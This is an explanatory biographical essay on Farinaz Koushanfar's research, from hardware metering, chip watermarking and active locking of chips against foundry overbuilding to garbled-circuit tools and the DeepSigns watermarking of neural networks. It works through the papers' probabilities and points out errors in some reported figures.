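# Farinaz Koushanfar: from chip security to the security of machine learning

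## Education and the first chip-counting scheme, to 2005

Farinaz Koushanfar is an Iranian-American electrical and computer engineer who works on the security of computer chips and of machine learning models. She is a professor at the University of California San Diego, where she co-directs the Center for Machine-Intelligence, Computing and Security, and a research scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain software company. Her early work on chips dealt with how a company that designs a chip can find out whether the factory that makes it is also making extra copies to sell.

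### Degrees and sensor networks

Koushanfar earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran in 1998. She finished a master's at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2000 under Miodrag Potkonjak, a computer scientist who worked on automated chip design and on ways to prove who had authored a design. She then earned a master's in statistics, with a thesis advised by David Brillinger, and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, both in 2005 according to UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles*. She spent the next year as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Illinois and joined Rice University in 2006.

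Accounts differ on who supervised her doctorate. Her page at UC San Diego lists Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, a Berkeley professor of chip design, and mentions Potkonjak only for the UCLA degree. Academic Tree, a user-edited genealogy of researchers, also lists only Sangiovanni-Vincentelli in its entry *Farinaz Koushanfar, Ph.D*. Some biographies add Potkonjak as joint supervisor. The entry in UCLA Computer Science's *Distinguished Alumni* lists both men and both degrees on one line, which could mean joint supervision or one advisor for each degree. Most likely Sangiovanni-Vincentelli was the advisor of record and Potkonjak a close collaborator throughout, since he kept publishing with her up to the year she graduated and afterward.

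Koushanfar's dissertation, *Ensuring Data Integrity in Sensor-Based Networked Systems* (2005), was about the integrity of data from sensor networks, not chip piracy. These networks consist of small devices that measure their surroundings and pass the readings on, and she had been working on them since UCLA. In *Coverage Problems in Wireless Ad-hoc Sensor Networks* (2001), Meguerdichian, Koushanfar and colleagues asked how well a scattered set of sensors watches over a field. Their worst case is an intruder who crosses the field while staying as far as possible from every sensor. To find the intruder's route, they divide the field into cells, each containing the points nearest to one sensor (a Voronoi diagram). The best route for the intruder follows the walls between cells. The algorithm weights each wall by its smallest distance to a sensor, picks a trial distance, discards every wall with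 a lower weight and checks whether a route across remains. It then raises or lowers the trial distance and repeats. The final distance is how close any intruder must come to a sensor at some point, and if adding a sensor shortens it, the network has improved. For the best case, a traveler who wants to stay close to the sensors, they instead use the lines that join neighboring sensors. A second 2001 paper, on how exposed a moving object is to such a network, appeared at the mobile-networking conference MobiCom, and UCLA Computer Science credits her with a best student paper award there.

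Little of this concerns security, but her work on chips in the same year was also based on turning an engineering problem into one about graphs, which are dots joined by lines.

### Why a designer could not count its own chips

Companies such as IBM, Intel and NEC historically designed chips and made them in their own plants. In *Hardware Metering* (2001), Koushanfar and Gang Qu, another former student of Potkonjak's, by then at the University of Maryland, described how fast that had changed in the previous five years. Foundries, which make chips only to other companies' designs, had taken almost a third of world semiconductor output, and design houses without factories, such as Xilinx and Broadcom, were the fastest-growing companies in the business.

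Under this arrangement the design house gives the foundry a complete design. The foundry turns it into masks, the stencils used to print the circuit onto silicon, and uses one set of masks to print every chip in the run. Nothing in the process stops the foundry from printing more chips than the customer ordered and selling the surplus, a practice known as overbuilding.

In an example from Koushanfar and Qu, a start-up orders 10 million chips. The first 2 million sell at once, but then sales slow even after the company cuts its price. A market survey finds about 12 million similar products already in use. The start-up suspects the foundry but has no evidence, because the chips are identical and none can be shown to have come from outside the order. A serial number printed on the package would not help much, since anyone can remove it.

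### Hardware metering

The remedy is to give each chip its own identity. Making separate masks for each chip would rule out mass production, so the difference has to be introduced after the masks have been used.

Koushanfar and Qu found a place for it in the control logic. The chips they studied have a datapath, which holds the adders, multipliers and registers (small stores for intermediate values), and a finite-state machine that tells the datapath which register to read or write at each step. Control logic often takes up less than 1% of the chip. When software generates the design, it must assign each value to a register. Values needed at the same time must go into different registers, but the choice is otherwise free. This is equivalent to coloring a graph in which each dot is a value, each color is a register, and a line joins any two values needed at the same time. Dots joined by a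 line must have different colors. Most real designs allow a vast number of colorings with the minimum number of colors, and all of them compute the same results. Swapping the roles of 15 registers alone gives 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, arrangements, the figure Koushanfar and Qu report for their smallest test designs.

The designer leaves the chip's control part programmable, and the foundry prints every chip from the same masks. After printing, each chip receives a different configuration, either through a small programmable memory or through a laser that burns selected connections in an added finite-state machine. The chips all do the same job, but each has its own pattern of control, and the designer keeps a list of the approved patterns. Later the designer buys chips on the open market and reads their patterns, for instance by putting the circuit into a state that normal operation never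 uses. A pattern that is missing from the list or shared by two chips is evidence of cheating.

A foundry that invents new identities for its surplus chips gets caught quickly. In the example above, 2 million of the 12 million chips would have identities that are not on the approved list, so each random purchase would have a one-in-six chance of exposing the fraud, and 25 purchases would have about a 99% chance. If a more careful foundry copies approved identities, the designer has to find two chips with the same identity to detect the fraud.

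How long that takes is a version of the birthday problem. Let the designer order n chips, and let the foundry make k copies of each, N = kn in all. (Koushanfar and Qu note that spreading the copies evenly gives a dishonest foundry its best chance of escape.) The probability that l random draws contain no duplicate is

P(no duplicate) = ∏ (1 − i(k − 1)/(N − i)), for i from 1 to l − 1.

Each factor is the probability that the next draw doesn't duplicate a chip already drawn. Once the designer holds i different chips, N − i remain on the market, and i(k − 1) of those duplicate one the designer already has. With n = 1,000 and k = 2, the second draw avoids a duplicate with probability 1,998/1,999 and the third with probability 1,996/1,998. The factors start close to 1 and fall steadily, and their product drops to about 0.53 after 50 draws and 0.07 after 100. Koushanfar and Qu subtract this product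 from one and call the result the designer's confidence in the foundry, which is 46.64% after 50 draws without a duplicate and 92.62% after 100.

The name "confidence" is misleading. The 92.62% is the probability that a foundry which had doubled the run would have been caught by then, not the probability that the foundry is honest, which also depends on how likely cheating was to begin with. After a single draw the "confidence" is zero, but that doesn't mean the foundry must be cheating. If the designer initially thinks an honest run and a doubled one are equally likely, 50 clean draws raise the probability of honesty to 65%. If the designer is initially 90% sure of a doubled run, 100 clean draws raise it to only 60%. Koushanfar and Qu confuse the two kinds of probability themselves when they write that, after 50 clean draws, the probability that the foundry made 10,000 chips instead of 1,000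 is below 33%. In fact, the chance of 50 clean draws would be below 33% if the foundry had made 10,000 chips.

The number of draws a designer needs grows with the square root of n, so for 10 million chips, all doubled, the same 92% chance of detection takes roughly 10,000 draws. That is still a tiny share of the market, but much more laboratory work than the worked example suggests. Cheating is also harder to detect when the foundry duplicates fewer identities. If it duplicates only 200 of the 1,000, the same proportion as in the 12-million-chip example, 100 draws will include a duplicate about three times in four.

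Once a duplicate appears, the designer will want to know how many more there are. To estimate this, Koushanfar and Qu assume in advance that every value of k is equally likely. The assumption fails if k has no upper limit, because their sum for the expected value then grows without bound. A designer would have to set a limit, such as the foundry's capacity.

Koushanfar and Qu present their scheme as the first for hardware metering, and the claim looks fair for counting chips. But an Oregon start-up, SiidTech, had already shown that tiny accidental differences between transistors could identify individual chips. Koushanfar and Qu discuss its method and offer a variant of their own scheme that reads the SiidTech identity. They preferred identities that the designer chooses, because two random ones may coincide and a chosen one can contain a cryptographic signature.

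Their experiments counted how many identities a design can supply but did not test whether the scheme could be defeated. A foundry able to configure the chips can presumably also copy a configuration. Passive metering like this finds surplus chips only after they reach the market, and it does not stop them from working. Koushanfar's later work at Rice on active metering was intended to address these limitations.

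### Signatures as design constraints

Two identical chips show that somebody made too many, but not who owns the design. To establish ownership, Koushanfar and Qu referred readers to watermarking, which hides the same signature in every copy to identify the author. Fingerprinting marks each copy differently to identify its recipient, so an owner who finds a leaked copy can tell whose it was. Hardware metering also gives each chip its own identity, but uses it to count chips that all went through one foundry.

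A circuit can't be watermarked with small changes, as a photograph can, because they would break it. A watermark can instead be hidden in the designer's choice among valid designs. Kahng, Lach and colleagues showed this in *Watermarking Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection* (1998), using a small logic puzzle with 14 true-or-false variables and 556 solutions. They translated a line of text naming their project and university into 38 extra conditions and added these to the puzzle, which left two solutions. If all solutions are equally likely, someone who solved the original puzzle without knowing about the text would have a 2 in 556 chance, or about 0.4%, of finding one of those two.

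In *Behavioral Synthesis Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection* (2005), Koushanfar, Hong and Potkonjak applied watermarking to the same register-assignment problem that metering had used. They describe their scheme as the first watermarking scheme for protecting designs when the article's first version was submitted for review. That cannot refer to 2003, when the journal received the manuscript, because Kahng's group, which included Potkonjak, had published by 1998, and Inki Hong and Potkonjak had published the work the article builds on in 1999. Koushanfar therefore helped to develop a method that her former advisor and his collaborators already had.

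To embed a signature, the designer first numbers the values in the circuit by how long the chip needs to keep them, then adds one artificial line to the graph for each bit of the signature. The line runs from the next value in the numbering to an odd-numbered value for a 1 or an even-numbered value for a 0. Each added line prevents two values from sharing a register when they otherwise could. The design software then colors the enlarged graph as usual. In a small filter with five registers, Koushanfar and colleagues encoded the characters "A7" as 14 bits, using 14 added lines. That filter has only 35 possible five-register assignments, so there is a 2.9% chance that someone else's software would produce the same one. In practice, the owner encrypts the signature first, so that the bits look random and only the holder of the key can read them.

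The evidence is as strong as it is unlikely that an ordinary design tool would meet all the added conditions by accident. With c registers, two unrelated values end up in different registers with a probability of roughly 1 − 1/c. For m added conditions the probability of coincidence is therefore

P = (1 − 1/c)^m.

One condition is almost no evidence of a mark, because an unmarked design with 23 registers meets it 96% of the time. On an artificial graph of 1,000 values and 23 registers, the group added 4,990 conditions without needing another register. By the group's formula, the probability that an unmarked design would meet them all is 4.65 × 10⁻⁹⁷. The formula treats the conditions as independent, which is not quite true, and the group concedes in the article that its "probability" is an approximation.

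Real circuits had less room for added conditions. Among the 15 that the group tested, a wavelet filter with 16 registers could take only 20 conditions before it needed a seventeenth register. By the formula, an unmarked design would meet all 20 about 28% of the time. A speech compressor with 45 registers could take 2,895 conditions, for which the probability is about 6 × 10⁻²⁹.

The article's headline overhead figures are harder to accept. It reports that reducing the probabilities of coincidence and of successful tampering to 10⁻⁵⁰ each takes between zero and six extra registers per design, with none for the speech compressor and six for a small controller that started with 17. But the speech compressor cannot reach 10⁻⁵⁰ without extra registers if it can hold only 2,895 conditions. For the controller, the listed 255-bit signature across 23 registers gives a probability of coincidence of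 about 1 in 80,000. So large designs can carry a convincing signature with little or no overhead, but small ones need extra registers even for a much weaker one.

A longer signature is stronger proof of ownership, but tampering is more likely to damage it. A thief who moves one value to another register may break a condition and so erase a bit of the signature. Koushanfar and colleagues use error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the owner rebuild the signature after losing some of it. They also consider a buyer, Bob, who adds his own signature to Alice's design and claims the design as his. Alice can produce a version with only her signature, while Bob's version contains both.

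Before taking this evidence to court, the owner has to recover the register assignment from the suspect chip, for example by stripping its layers and scanning the circuit. Kahng and colleagues point out that to convince anyone else, the owner must then reveal the signature and the conditions that encode it, and whoever learns where those are knows what to remove. The 2005 article mentions in one sentence that a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals only that a statement is true, could establish that the signature is present without disclosing its content or location.

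## Rice University, 2006 to 2015: locking chips after manufacture

At Rice, where she was an assistant professor, Koushanfar's research moved from counting chips to locking them, so that a chip does nothing useful until its designer unlocks it.

### Active metering

In *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (2007), Koushanfar and Alkabani, a graduate student at Rice, built such a lock from the finite-state machine in the chip's control logic. The machine stores its current state in flip-flops, which hold one bit each, so k flip-flops can represent 2^k states. The researchers added flip-flops until the design's own states were a tiny share of the total. A chip in one of the added states does not do its job, but they connected these states so that each has a route to the reset state, where normal operation begins.

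A small extra circuit sets each chip's starting state. For each bit of that state, it has a pair of cross-coupled logic gates that settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on accidental differences between transistors. This is a simple physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on manufacturing variation and so differs from chip to chip. Chips made from the same masks therefore start in different states, nearly all of them locked.

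The foundry reads the flip-flops, as it would during ordinary testing, and sends the values to the designer. The designer finds that state in the state diagram, picks a route to the reset state and sends back the inputs that take the chip along it. These inputs are the chip's key, which it stores in permanent memory and replays every time it starts. A few of the bits are unstable (the circuit's inventors reported that 96% were stable), so the design needs error correction. The foundry has every gate and wire but no state diagram, and Alkabani and Koushanfar argue that it could only try input sequences blindly.

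One of their examples is a machine with five states, which needs three flip-flops. Adding two more flip-flops makes 32 states, 27 of them new. Suppose a chip powers up in state 22, and the diagram shows that an input of 1 leads from there to state 9 and an input of 0 leads from state 9 to the reset state. The key for that chip is then 1, 0. With two added flip-flops, about 16% of chips (5 in 32) would power up already unlocked. With 12 added, as in some of the experiments, the share falls to 0.015%.

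The keys also have to differ from chip to chip. If the designer orders d chips, the probability that no two share a wake-up state is

P(all different) = ∏ (1 − i/2^k), for i from 1 to d − 1.

Alkabani and Koushanfar tell the designer to set this probability low, but they must mean high. Avoiding shared states takes many more flip-flops than locking does. In their example, with 30 flip-flops and 100 original states, fewer than one chip in ten million would start unlocked. But if the start-up from the 2001 paper used those numbers for its order of 10 million chips, almost 1% of all possible states would belong to a chip with a known key. About 18,500 of the foundry's 2 million surplus chips would power up in one of those states, and the foundry could unlock them with keys it already had. It takes 66 flip-flops to bring the chance that any two of the 10 million chips share a state below one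 in a million.

The same mechanism can disable a chip after sale. The designer adds "black holes", which are groups of states with no way out, and transitions into them from the working states. A chip could take such a transition when it detects tampering, or when the designer, monitoring it over the internet, sends the right signal. Black holes also make it harder to unlock a chip by guessing. In simulations with 12 added flip-flops, random inputs took roughly 80,000 attempts on average to unlock the machine. With 18, the average was above 900,000, and the true figure must be higher because the simulation stopped at a million attempts. With one black hole, nearly every attack failed within that limit.

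Alkabani and Koushanfar tested the lock in software on standard test circuits, because they could not afford the $500,000 they were quoted for a real chip. Adding 12 flip-flops increased the area of one of the smaller circuits by 86% and more than doubled its power use. (Their tables give the 86% as 0.86, because the columns headed "%" contain fractions.) For the largest circuit, the increases were about 0.6% in area and 1% in power. Only the smallest circuit became slower. A serious lock would need more than 12 flip-flops, and they estimate that 100 would add six times as much overhead as 15, or about 5% of the largest circuit's area. They expect the share to be lower in modern chips, which are much bigger.

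They call this the first active metering scheme. Rice's press release, *Microchip fingerprints used to lock out chip pirates* (2008), mentions earlier schemes that required the one-time use of an ID to unlock a chip, so locking itself was not new. In the same release, Koushanfar claims more narrowly that hers was the first remote activation scheme to exploit a chip's own uncopyable variation. That is consistent with the 2007 paper's review of earlier work, which used such variation to identify or authenticate chips but not to lock them.

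### A proof, and a way around the lock

The 2007 paper did not prove that the foundry could not work out the keys from the circuit. Koushanfar (2012), in *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance*, set out to do so. (Potkonjak, her former advisor, was the journal's editor for the article.)

Koushanfar starts from the way a program checks a password. The program can store a hash, a scrambled version of the password that nobody can feasibly unscramble, and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types. Someone who reads the program then learns nothing useful without guessing the password. Cryptographers had already proved this for programs with many passwords, each of which releases its own output. Koushanfar treats every locked state as such a program, with a few long passwords that each lead to a neighboring state. An unlocking route is a chain of these programs,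 and the earlier results also cover chains. A foundry that has learned one chip's route therefore gets no help with the next chip, as long as the two routes differ in at least one state.

The proof holds in the random oracle model, which replaces the hash with an ideal function that returns an unrelated random value for each new input. Cryptographers often accept that idealization, but Koushanfar's assumptions about chips are harder to accept. She writes that the software that turns the state diagram into gates "must be an obfuscating compiler" for the scheme to be secure. She uses a real hash function to generate the passwords before that software runs, but doesn't show that the resulting gates hide the passwords. She also assumes that the PUF is random, reasonably stable and hard to remove, and that any significant change to the circuit would cost the foundry as much as designing a new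 chip.

The new construction adds more circuitry than the old one. With 20 added flip-flops and keys of at least 512 bits, it added about 1,400 gates to each test circuit regardless of the circuit's size, increasing area by an average of 13% in the larger half of the set. Koushanfar also put the lock on a video decoder running on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can configure after manufacture. The decoder grew by 6.7% in equivalent gates, not counting the PUF.

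Six years later, *On the Difficulty of FSM-based Hardware Obfuscation* (2018), by Fyrbiak, Wallat and colleagues in Bochum and Massachusetts, showed how to bypass the lock. The signals by which the state machine controls the rest of the chip depend only on the original states, not the locked ones, so an attacker can identify the original states from the gates that produce those signals. The reset state is usually recognizable because it initializes the chip's registers. The attacker then alters the circuit to start in that state, and no longer needs a key.

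The attack doesn't use the keys, so the 2012 proof, which is about hiding them, still holds but is largely irrelevant. Longer keys or more flip-flops don't help either. For small locks, Fyrbiak and colleagues could also recover the key. With 18 flip-flops and 8 input signals, reading the circuit takes at most 2^26 steps, or a couple of minutes on an ordinary computer. The 2007 simulations had reported no successful guess in that case.

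How much the attack matters for overbuilding depends on how hard it is to alter the circuit. Fyrbiak and colleagues worked with FPGA designs, which can be altered by changing the configuration data. On a conventional chip the foundry would need to modify the masks, which Koushanfar had assumed to be as hard as starting over. That assumption seems to overstate the difficulty when the change is confined to a few gates in the control logic, but neither side tested it on a manufactured chip.

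One defense is to make the locked states also produce plausible but false control signals, so that an attacker can't easily tell them from the original states. Fyrbiak and colleagues agree that this works, but not for every design, since a state machine that moves a physical device can't safely send it false commands. They instead propose an FPGA design that reconfigures parts of its own control logic while running, so that there is no fixed circuit to analyze.

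### EPIC and unclonable functions

In 2008 Koushanfar, with Jarrod Roy and Igor Markov of the University of Michigan, presented EPIC (Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits), an early form of logic locking. It locks a chip's ordinary logic rather than its state machine. As Koushanfar explains in a later survey, also called *Hardware Metering*, the designer inserts XOR gates into selected wires and connects each gate to one bit of a key. A wrong bit inverts the signal on that wire.

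All chips of one design share that key, so the designer must keep it from the foundry. Each chip generates its own public and private keys when it first starts. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the shared key and then signs the result. Only that chip can decrypt the message, and it accepts only messages with the designer's signature. EPIC needs cryptographic hardware on the chip, which makes it better suited to large chips than to small ones.

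Other researchers soon pointed out that EPIC was vulnerable if the designer signed before encrypting. Koushanfar replied in the survey that the latest version specified the order, and that nobody knew of a successful attack on the logic itself.

Such attacks came later and used SAT solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a large set of logical conditions. An attacker who has the circuit and one unlocked chip bought on the market can use the solver to find an input for which the remaining candidate keys give different outputs. Trying that input on the working chip rules out every key that produces the wrong output, and a modest number of rounds is often enough to break simple XOR locks. By 2017 researchers had extended the method to more elaborate locks. The *Conference Program* (2017) of the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design (ICCAD), a major meeting on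 chip-design software, lists a solver-based attack from Northwestern University on locks that add loops to the logic. Other researchers have designed locks meant to defeat the solver, including one by Roshanisefat, Kamali and colleagues for chips that restrict outside access to their flip-flops.

Even if a foundry knew EPIC's shared key, it couldn't activate surplus chips in the normal way, because it can't forge the designer's signature. It would have to change the masks to build the key into the circuit, so the protection again depends on how hard the masks are to change.

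Koushanfar's other main contribution of 2008, "Lightweight Secure PUFs", with Mehrdad Majzoobi and Potkonjak, was about the unclonable circuits themselves. Active metering needs only one fixed response per chip, but other uses, such as proving a device's identity over a network, need a PUF that can respond to many challenges. In a common design, two signals race along paths set by the challenge, and the circuit outputs a 0 or a 1 depending on which arrives first. Because the result depends on a sum of small delays, a machine learning model trained on enough challenges and responses can estimate those delays and predict the remaining responses. Majzoobi, Koushanfar and Potkonjak made this harder by scrambling the challenge differently for several races and combining the results.

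Later researchers still trained models that predicted the combined responses, at least when the number of races was small. Adding races makes the model harder to train, but it also makes the responses less reliable, because an error in any one race can flip the output.

Prediction is much less of a problem for active metering, where the foundry reads the response anyway. The danger is instead that the foundry replaces the PUF with a memory containing the response of a chip it has already paid to unlock. In 2012 Koushanfar proposed making the PUF part of a path whose timing the rest of the circuit depends on, so that removing it would disrupt the chip's operation. This, too, assumes that the foundry can't afford to rework the design.

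### Hardware trojans

A foundry that can make extra chips can also alter the design. In "A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection" (2010), Mohammad Tehranipoor and Koushanfar reviewed hardware trojans, which are hidden malicious functions that typically stay inactive until triggered. They classified trojans by physical form (such as size and placement on the chip), by what activates them, and by what they do once active, such as leaking information or changing the chip's function. By early 2024 the survey was her most cited paper, with 1,034 citations, according to Exaly's *Farinaz Koushanfar publication by citations* (2024). Later, in San Diego, she looked for trojans in neural networks.

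One approach to detecting trojans grew out of work on identifying chips. Even an idle gate leaks a little current, and the amount depends on its inputs. In an example from Koushanfar's metering survey, a two-input NAND gate nominally leaks 37.8 nanoamperes when both inputs are 0 and 454.5 when both are 1. Manufacturing variation multiplies these figures by a factor that differs from gate to gate. An engineer can find the factors by measuring the whole chip's leakage under many different inputs and solving the resulting system of linear equations. The factors identify the chip without added circuitry, so the method works even on old designs. The same measurements can help reveal trojans, because extra gates add leakage that the original circuit would not produce.

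### Honors and adoption

The chip lock earned Koushanfar two of her early honors, a Young Faculty Award from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 2007 and a place on MIT Technology Review's 2008 list of innovators under 35. The magazine's profile, *Farinaz Koushanfar* (Savage, 2008), describes a somewhat different system from the one in the 2007 paper. In the profile, the ID comes from signal races, and the chip contacts its designer over the internet when the buyer first uses it. A National Science Foundation CAREER grant, for young faculty, and a Navy grant helped pay for the 2012 work. She also received young-researcher awards from the Navy and the Army, and the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, which some accounts date to 2009 and others to 2010.

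The date of her ICCAD award, given each year to an influential older paper, is also confusing. ICCAD's own program shows that "Lightweight Secure PUFs", published in 2008, won in 2017, but UC San Diego's *2018 ICCAD Ten Year Retrospective Most Influential Paper Award* gives the year as 2018. The later date would fit the rule that winning papers should be ten years old, which appears in *William J. McCalla Award*, a page from IEEE CEDA, one of the sponsors. However, the *Conference Program* for 2018 names a different 2008 paper, on three-dimensional chips. ICCAD's *History* lists no winning paper from 2007, although Koushanfar also had a paper at that year's conference, on locks that a chip keeps checking while it runs. None of these pages explains why the conference skipped 2007 papers.

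The award is for influence on both research and industrial practice, but there is little evidence that industry used these methods. Savage reports that Koushanfar had made prototypes and that several chip makers were interested. In *Designing Chips that Protect Themselves*, an undated article from her Rice years, Koushanfar and Markov wrote that hardware security methods had not been "adopted widely enough to make an impact". They blamed the overhead in cost, power and performance, and conceded that active metering did not address several known types of attack. PUFs did give rise to at least one company, Intrinsic ID, but it was not based on her designs. Former Philips researchers who had worked on PUFs for FPGAs founded it, according to the company's *CHES Celebrates 25 Years*.

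## UC San Diego, 2015 to 2019: from chips to neural networks

Koushanfar very likely moved to San Diego in 2015. The engineering school's profile ends her Rice years in 2015, and UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's *Meet the Jacobs School's 17 new faculty* (2015) listed her among that year's hires in October. Her own page at UC San Diego says 2016, but it also says she spent nine years at Rice, where she started in 2006, which points to 2015.

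At San Diego she founded the Center for Machine-Intelligence, Computing and Security with Tara Javidi, an electrical engineer who studies how a system should choose which data to collect. They wanted to design hardware, software and learning algorithms together, so that machine learning could run securely on devices with little power or memory, such as drones and medical devices. The center probably existed by September 2017, because its website quotes Koushanfar on the state of the research in that month. Its undated brochure lists 24 other faculty members, including Andrew Kahng, whose group published the 1998 watermarking paper.

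The center, known as MICS, was called the Center for Machine-Integrated Computing and Security in early 2019, when it opened a joint laboratory with the Technical University of Darmstadt. The laboratory's subjects included watermarks and fingerprints for machine learning models, according to UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's *International Research Collaboration* (2019). By December 2024 the university had replaced "Machine-Integrated" in the center's name with "Machine-Intelligence", which kept the initials but put more weight on AI. The center's current mission statement also emphasizes AI and is largely about language models and other generative systems.

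### Chip-design tools for encrypted computing

In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Farinaz Koushanfar on Securing Hardware in the Emerging Physical/Logical World*, Koushanfar explained how her hardware and software research fit together. She suggested that locks like those of active metering could also "control and attest the software and data running on the IC". But her main example was a cryptography problem that she and her colleagues had worked on using chip design tools.

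A garbled circuit lets two parties, Alice and Bob, compute something from their combined data without showing each other the data. In the classic example, two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, proposed the method in the 1980s. Alice and Bob first express the calculation as a logic circuit. For each wire, Alice picks two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, she makes a table with four rows, one for each combination of inputs, and in each row she uses the two input keys to encrypt the key for the correct output. She sends Bob the tables and the keys for her own inputs. Bob gets the keys for his inputs through oblivious transfer, a protocol that doesn't show Alice which keys he took. He can then decrypt one row of each table, gate by gate. The keys look random to him, so he learns only the final result, once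 Alice tells him what the last keys stand for. The basic version assumes that both follow the protocol.

An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, needs no table if the two keys on every wire differ by the same secret number, because Bob can get the output key by combining the input keys. The total work therefore depends mainly on the number of other gates, such as ANDs.

In 2015, when Koushanfar was still at Rice, Songhori, Hussain and colleagues treated the search for an efficient circuit as an ordinary chip-design job in *TinyGarble*. Engineers already had synthesis tools, programs that turn a chip's description into gates and then minimize the resources those gates use. The group gave these tools a library that listed XOR gates as using few resources and all other gates as using many.

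They also used circuits with memory, like the finite-state machines that Koushanfar had locked. To add two 1,024-bit numbers, such a circuit can use a single one-bit adder 1,024 times and store the carry after each step. Alice still has to garble every step, so this doesn't reduce the total number of encrypted gates, but it shrinks the circuit enough to fit in a processor's fast cache memory. For 1,024-bit multiplication, Songhori and colleagues cut the memory required by a factor of 4,172 and the number of non-XOR gates by 67%. They could also garble a simple general-purpose processor, which lets one party keep its program secret while the other keeps its data secret.

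Koushanfar told IEEE that this work had "totally changed the efficiency" of such protocols. The savings in memory support her claim, but the savings in gates vary widely. In *The Fusion of Secure Function Evaluation and Logic Synthesis*, Hussain, Riazi and Koushanfar compared TinyGarble with Frigate, a 2016 compiler written specially for garbled circuits. TinyGarble needed 38% fewer non-XOR gates for AES encryption and 78% fewer for counting the differences between two 160-bit strings. But it saved only two gates for 1,024-bit addition (1,023 against 1,025) and two for 32-bit multiplication (993 against 995).

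Koushanfar's group then applied garbled circuits to neural networks, so that a client could get a prediction from a company's network without showing the company the input. DeepSecure (2018) translated the network into a circuit with chip-design tools. XONN (2019) also changed the network to suit the circuit, restricting most of its numbers to +1 and −1. Multiplying two such numbers requires only an XNOR gate, an inverted XOR, which takes no more work to garble than XOR itself. The XONN team reported that their system ran up to seven times as fast as Gazelle, a rival system from 2018.

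### DeepSigns

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next layer, and they are fixed after training. Its activations are the values the units take for a particular input.

Training a large network is expensive, so a company may want to be able to prove that a competitor is running a copy of its network. In 2017, Yusuke Uchida and colleagues in Japan showed how to write a watermark into the weights. In *DeepSigns*, Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) wrote it into the activations instead, and they published a conference version the next year. Their method works because many different sets of weights give a network about the same accuracy, so the owner can choose one that carries a watermark. The constraint-based chip watermark of 2005 relied on a similar freedom to choose among register assignments.

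Take a network that sorts images into ten classes. At a given layer, images of one class produce activations that cluster around an average, and the researchers model each cluster as a bell curve in many dimensions. The signature goes into the center of the cluster. The owner picks one or more classes, a random string of bits and a secret matrix A of random numbers, with one column for each bit. If μ is the center of a chosen class, the rule for reading bit j is

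b_j = 1 if (μA)_j > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The paper converts each product to a number between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function and sets the bit to 1 if the result is above 0.5, which is equivalent to checking whether the product is positive. Suppose a layer has three units with average activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, and one column of A is 1.2, −0.4 and −0.9. The sum is 0.96 − 0.04 − 0.45 = 0.47, so the bit is 1. If the owner's string has a 0 in that place, training must move the center until the sum is negative.

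It does this by minimizing a total penalty:

loss = loss₀ + λ₁ loss₁ + λ₂ loss₂.

Here loss₀ is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The term loss₁ keeps the activations of each class close to their own center and away from the others, and loss₂ penalizes wrong signature bits. Rouhani and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.01, small enough that the network still learned its normal task.

To test a suspect model, the owner runs about 1% of the training data through it and averages the activations for the marked classes. The owner then multiplies the averages by A and counts how many bits differ from the original string. This is a white-box test because it requires access to the model's internal activations.

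If the suspect model runs as an online service, the owner sees only its answers and needs a black-box test. The researchers generate random images and keep those whose activations fall where the training data rarely do. They give each image a random label, then train the finished network a little further on these images mixed with ordinary ones until it learns the labels. The secret key consists of images to which the marked network gives their assigned labels and the original network did not. A copy should reproduce these labels, which an unrelated network should match only by chance.

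With 20 key images and ten classes, chance agreement means two matches on average. Rouhani and colleagues count a model as a copy if it gets fewer than 13 labels wrong, which is to say at least eight right. An unrelated network would do that with probability

P(false alarm) = Σ C(20, m) × 0.1^m × 0.9^(20 − m), for m from 8 to 20,

where C(20, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the 20 images. This comes to about 0.04%, or one in 2,400, and none of the six unmarked networks in their test raised a false alarm. The calculation doesn't cover a dishonest claimant, who could query someone else's model and then present its answers as his own key. An owner would also need to show that the key existed first.

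The researchers tried both tests on a small network for handwritten digits and on two networks, one small and one larger, for photographs of ten kinds of object. Marking lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, on the digits, and raised it by two to three points on the small photograph network. They suggest that the mark made the network less likely to fit its training data too closely.

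They next tried to damage the marks by pruning, which sets a network's smallest weights to zero to make it more compact. The white-box mark survived the removal of up to 90% of the weights for digits and up to 99% for photographs, although a separate comparison gives a limit of 80% for the larger photograph network. The black-box mark survived only up to 60% and 35%. Rouhani and colleagues argue that pruning a network enough to erase the mark also ruins its accuracy. Their argument is plausible at 90% but much less so at 35%, since compression methods of the time often removed far more than a third of the weights with little loss of accuracy.

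Fine-tuning (further training without the watermark terms) erased neither mark, even after 200 passes through the data. The attack was mild because it used the low learning rate from the end of normal training, yet it cut the accuracy of the white-box version of the small photograph network from 81% to 60%. For the black-box version of that network, the paper lists an accuracy of 98.6% after fine-tuning. That must be a mistake, since the network started at 81% and the figures are nearly the same as those for the digits.

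An attacker who knows the method could also try to overwrite the mark with a new one. The white-box signature survived this attack intact. Uchida's weight-based mark lost 31% of its bits under the mildest version and about half under the strongest, which is no better than guessing. The black-box mark lost more than 40% of its labels. With 20 key images, the overwritten copies gave an average of 8.3 to 9.2 wrong labels, depending on the network. That average is below the limit of 13, but individual copies could still exceed the limit and go undetected.

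The perfect white-box scores also mean less for the two smaller networks, because their signatures were only four bits long. An unrelated network would match four random bits one time in 16. The larger network's signature had 128 bits, which makes an accidental match practically impossible. Rouhani and colleagues report no white-box test on unmarked networks. They write that the fine-tuning results cover that case, but all the fine-tuned networks had carried the mark.

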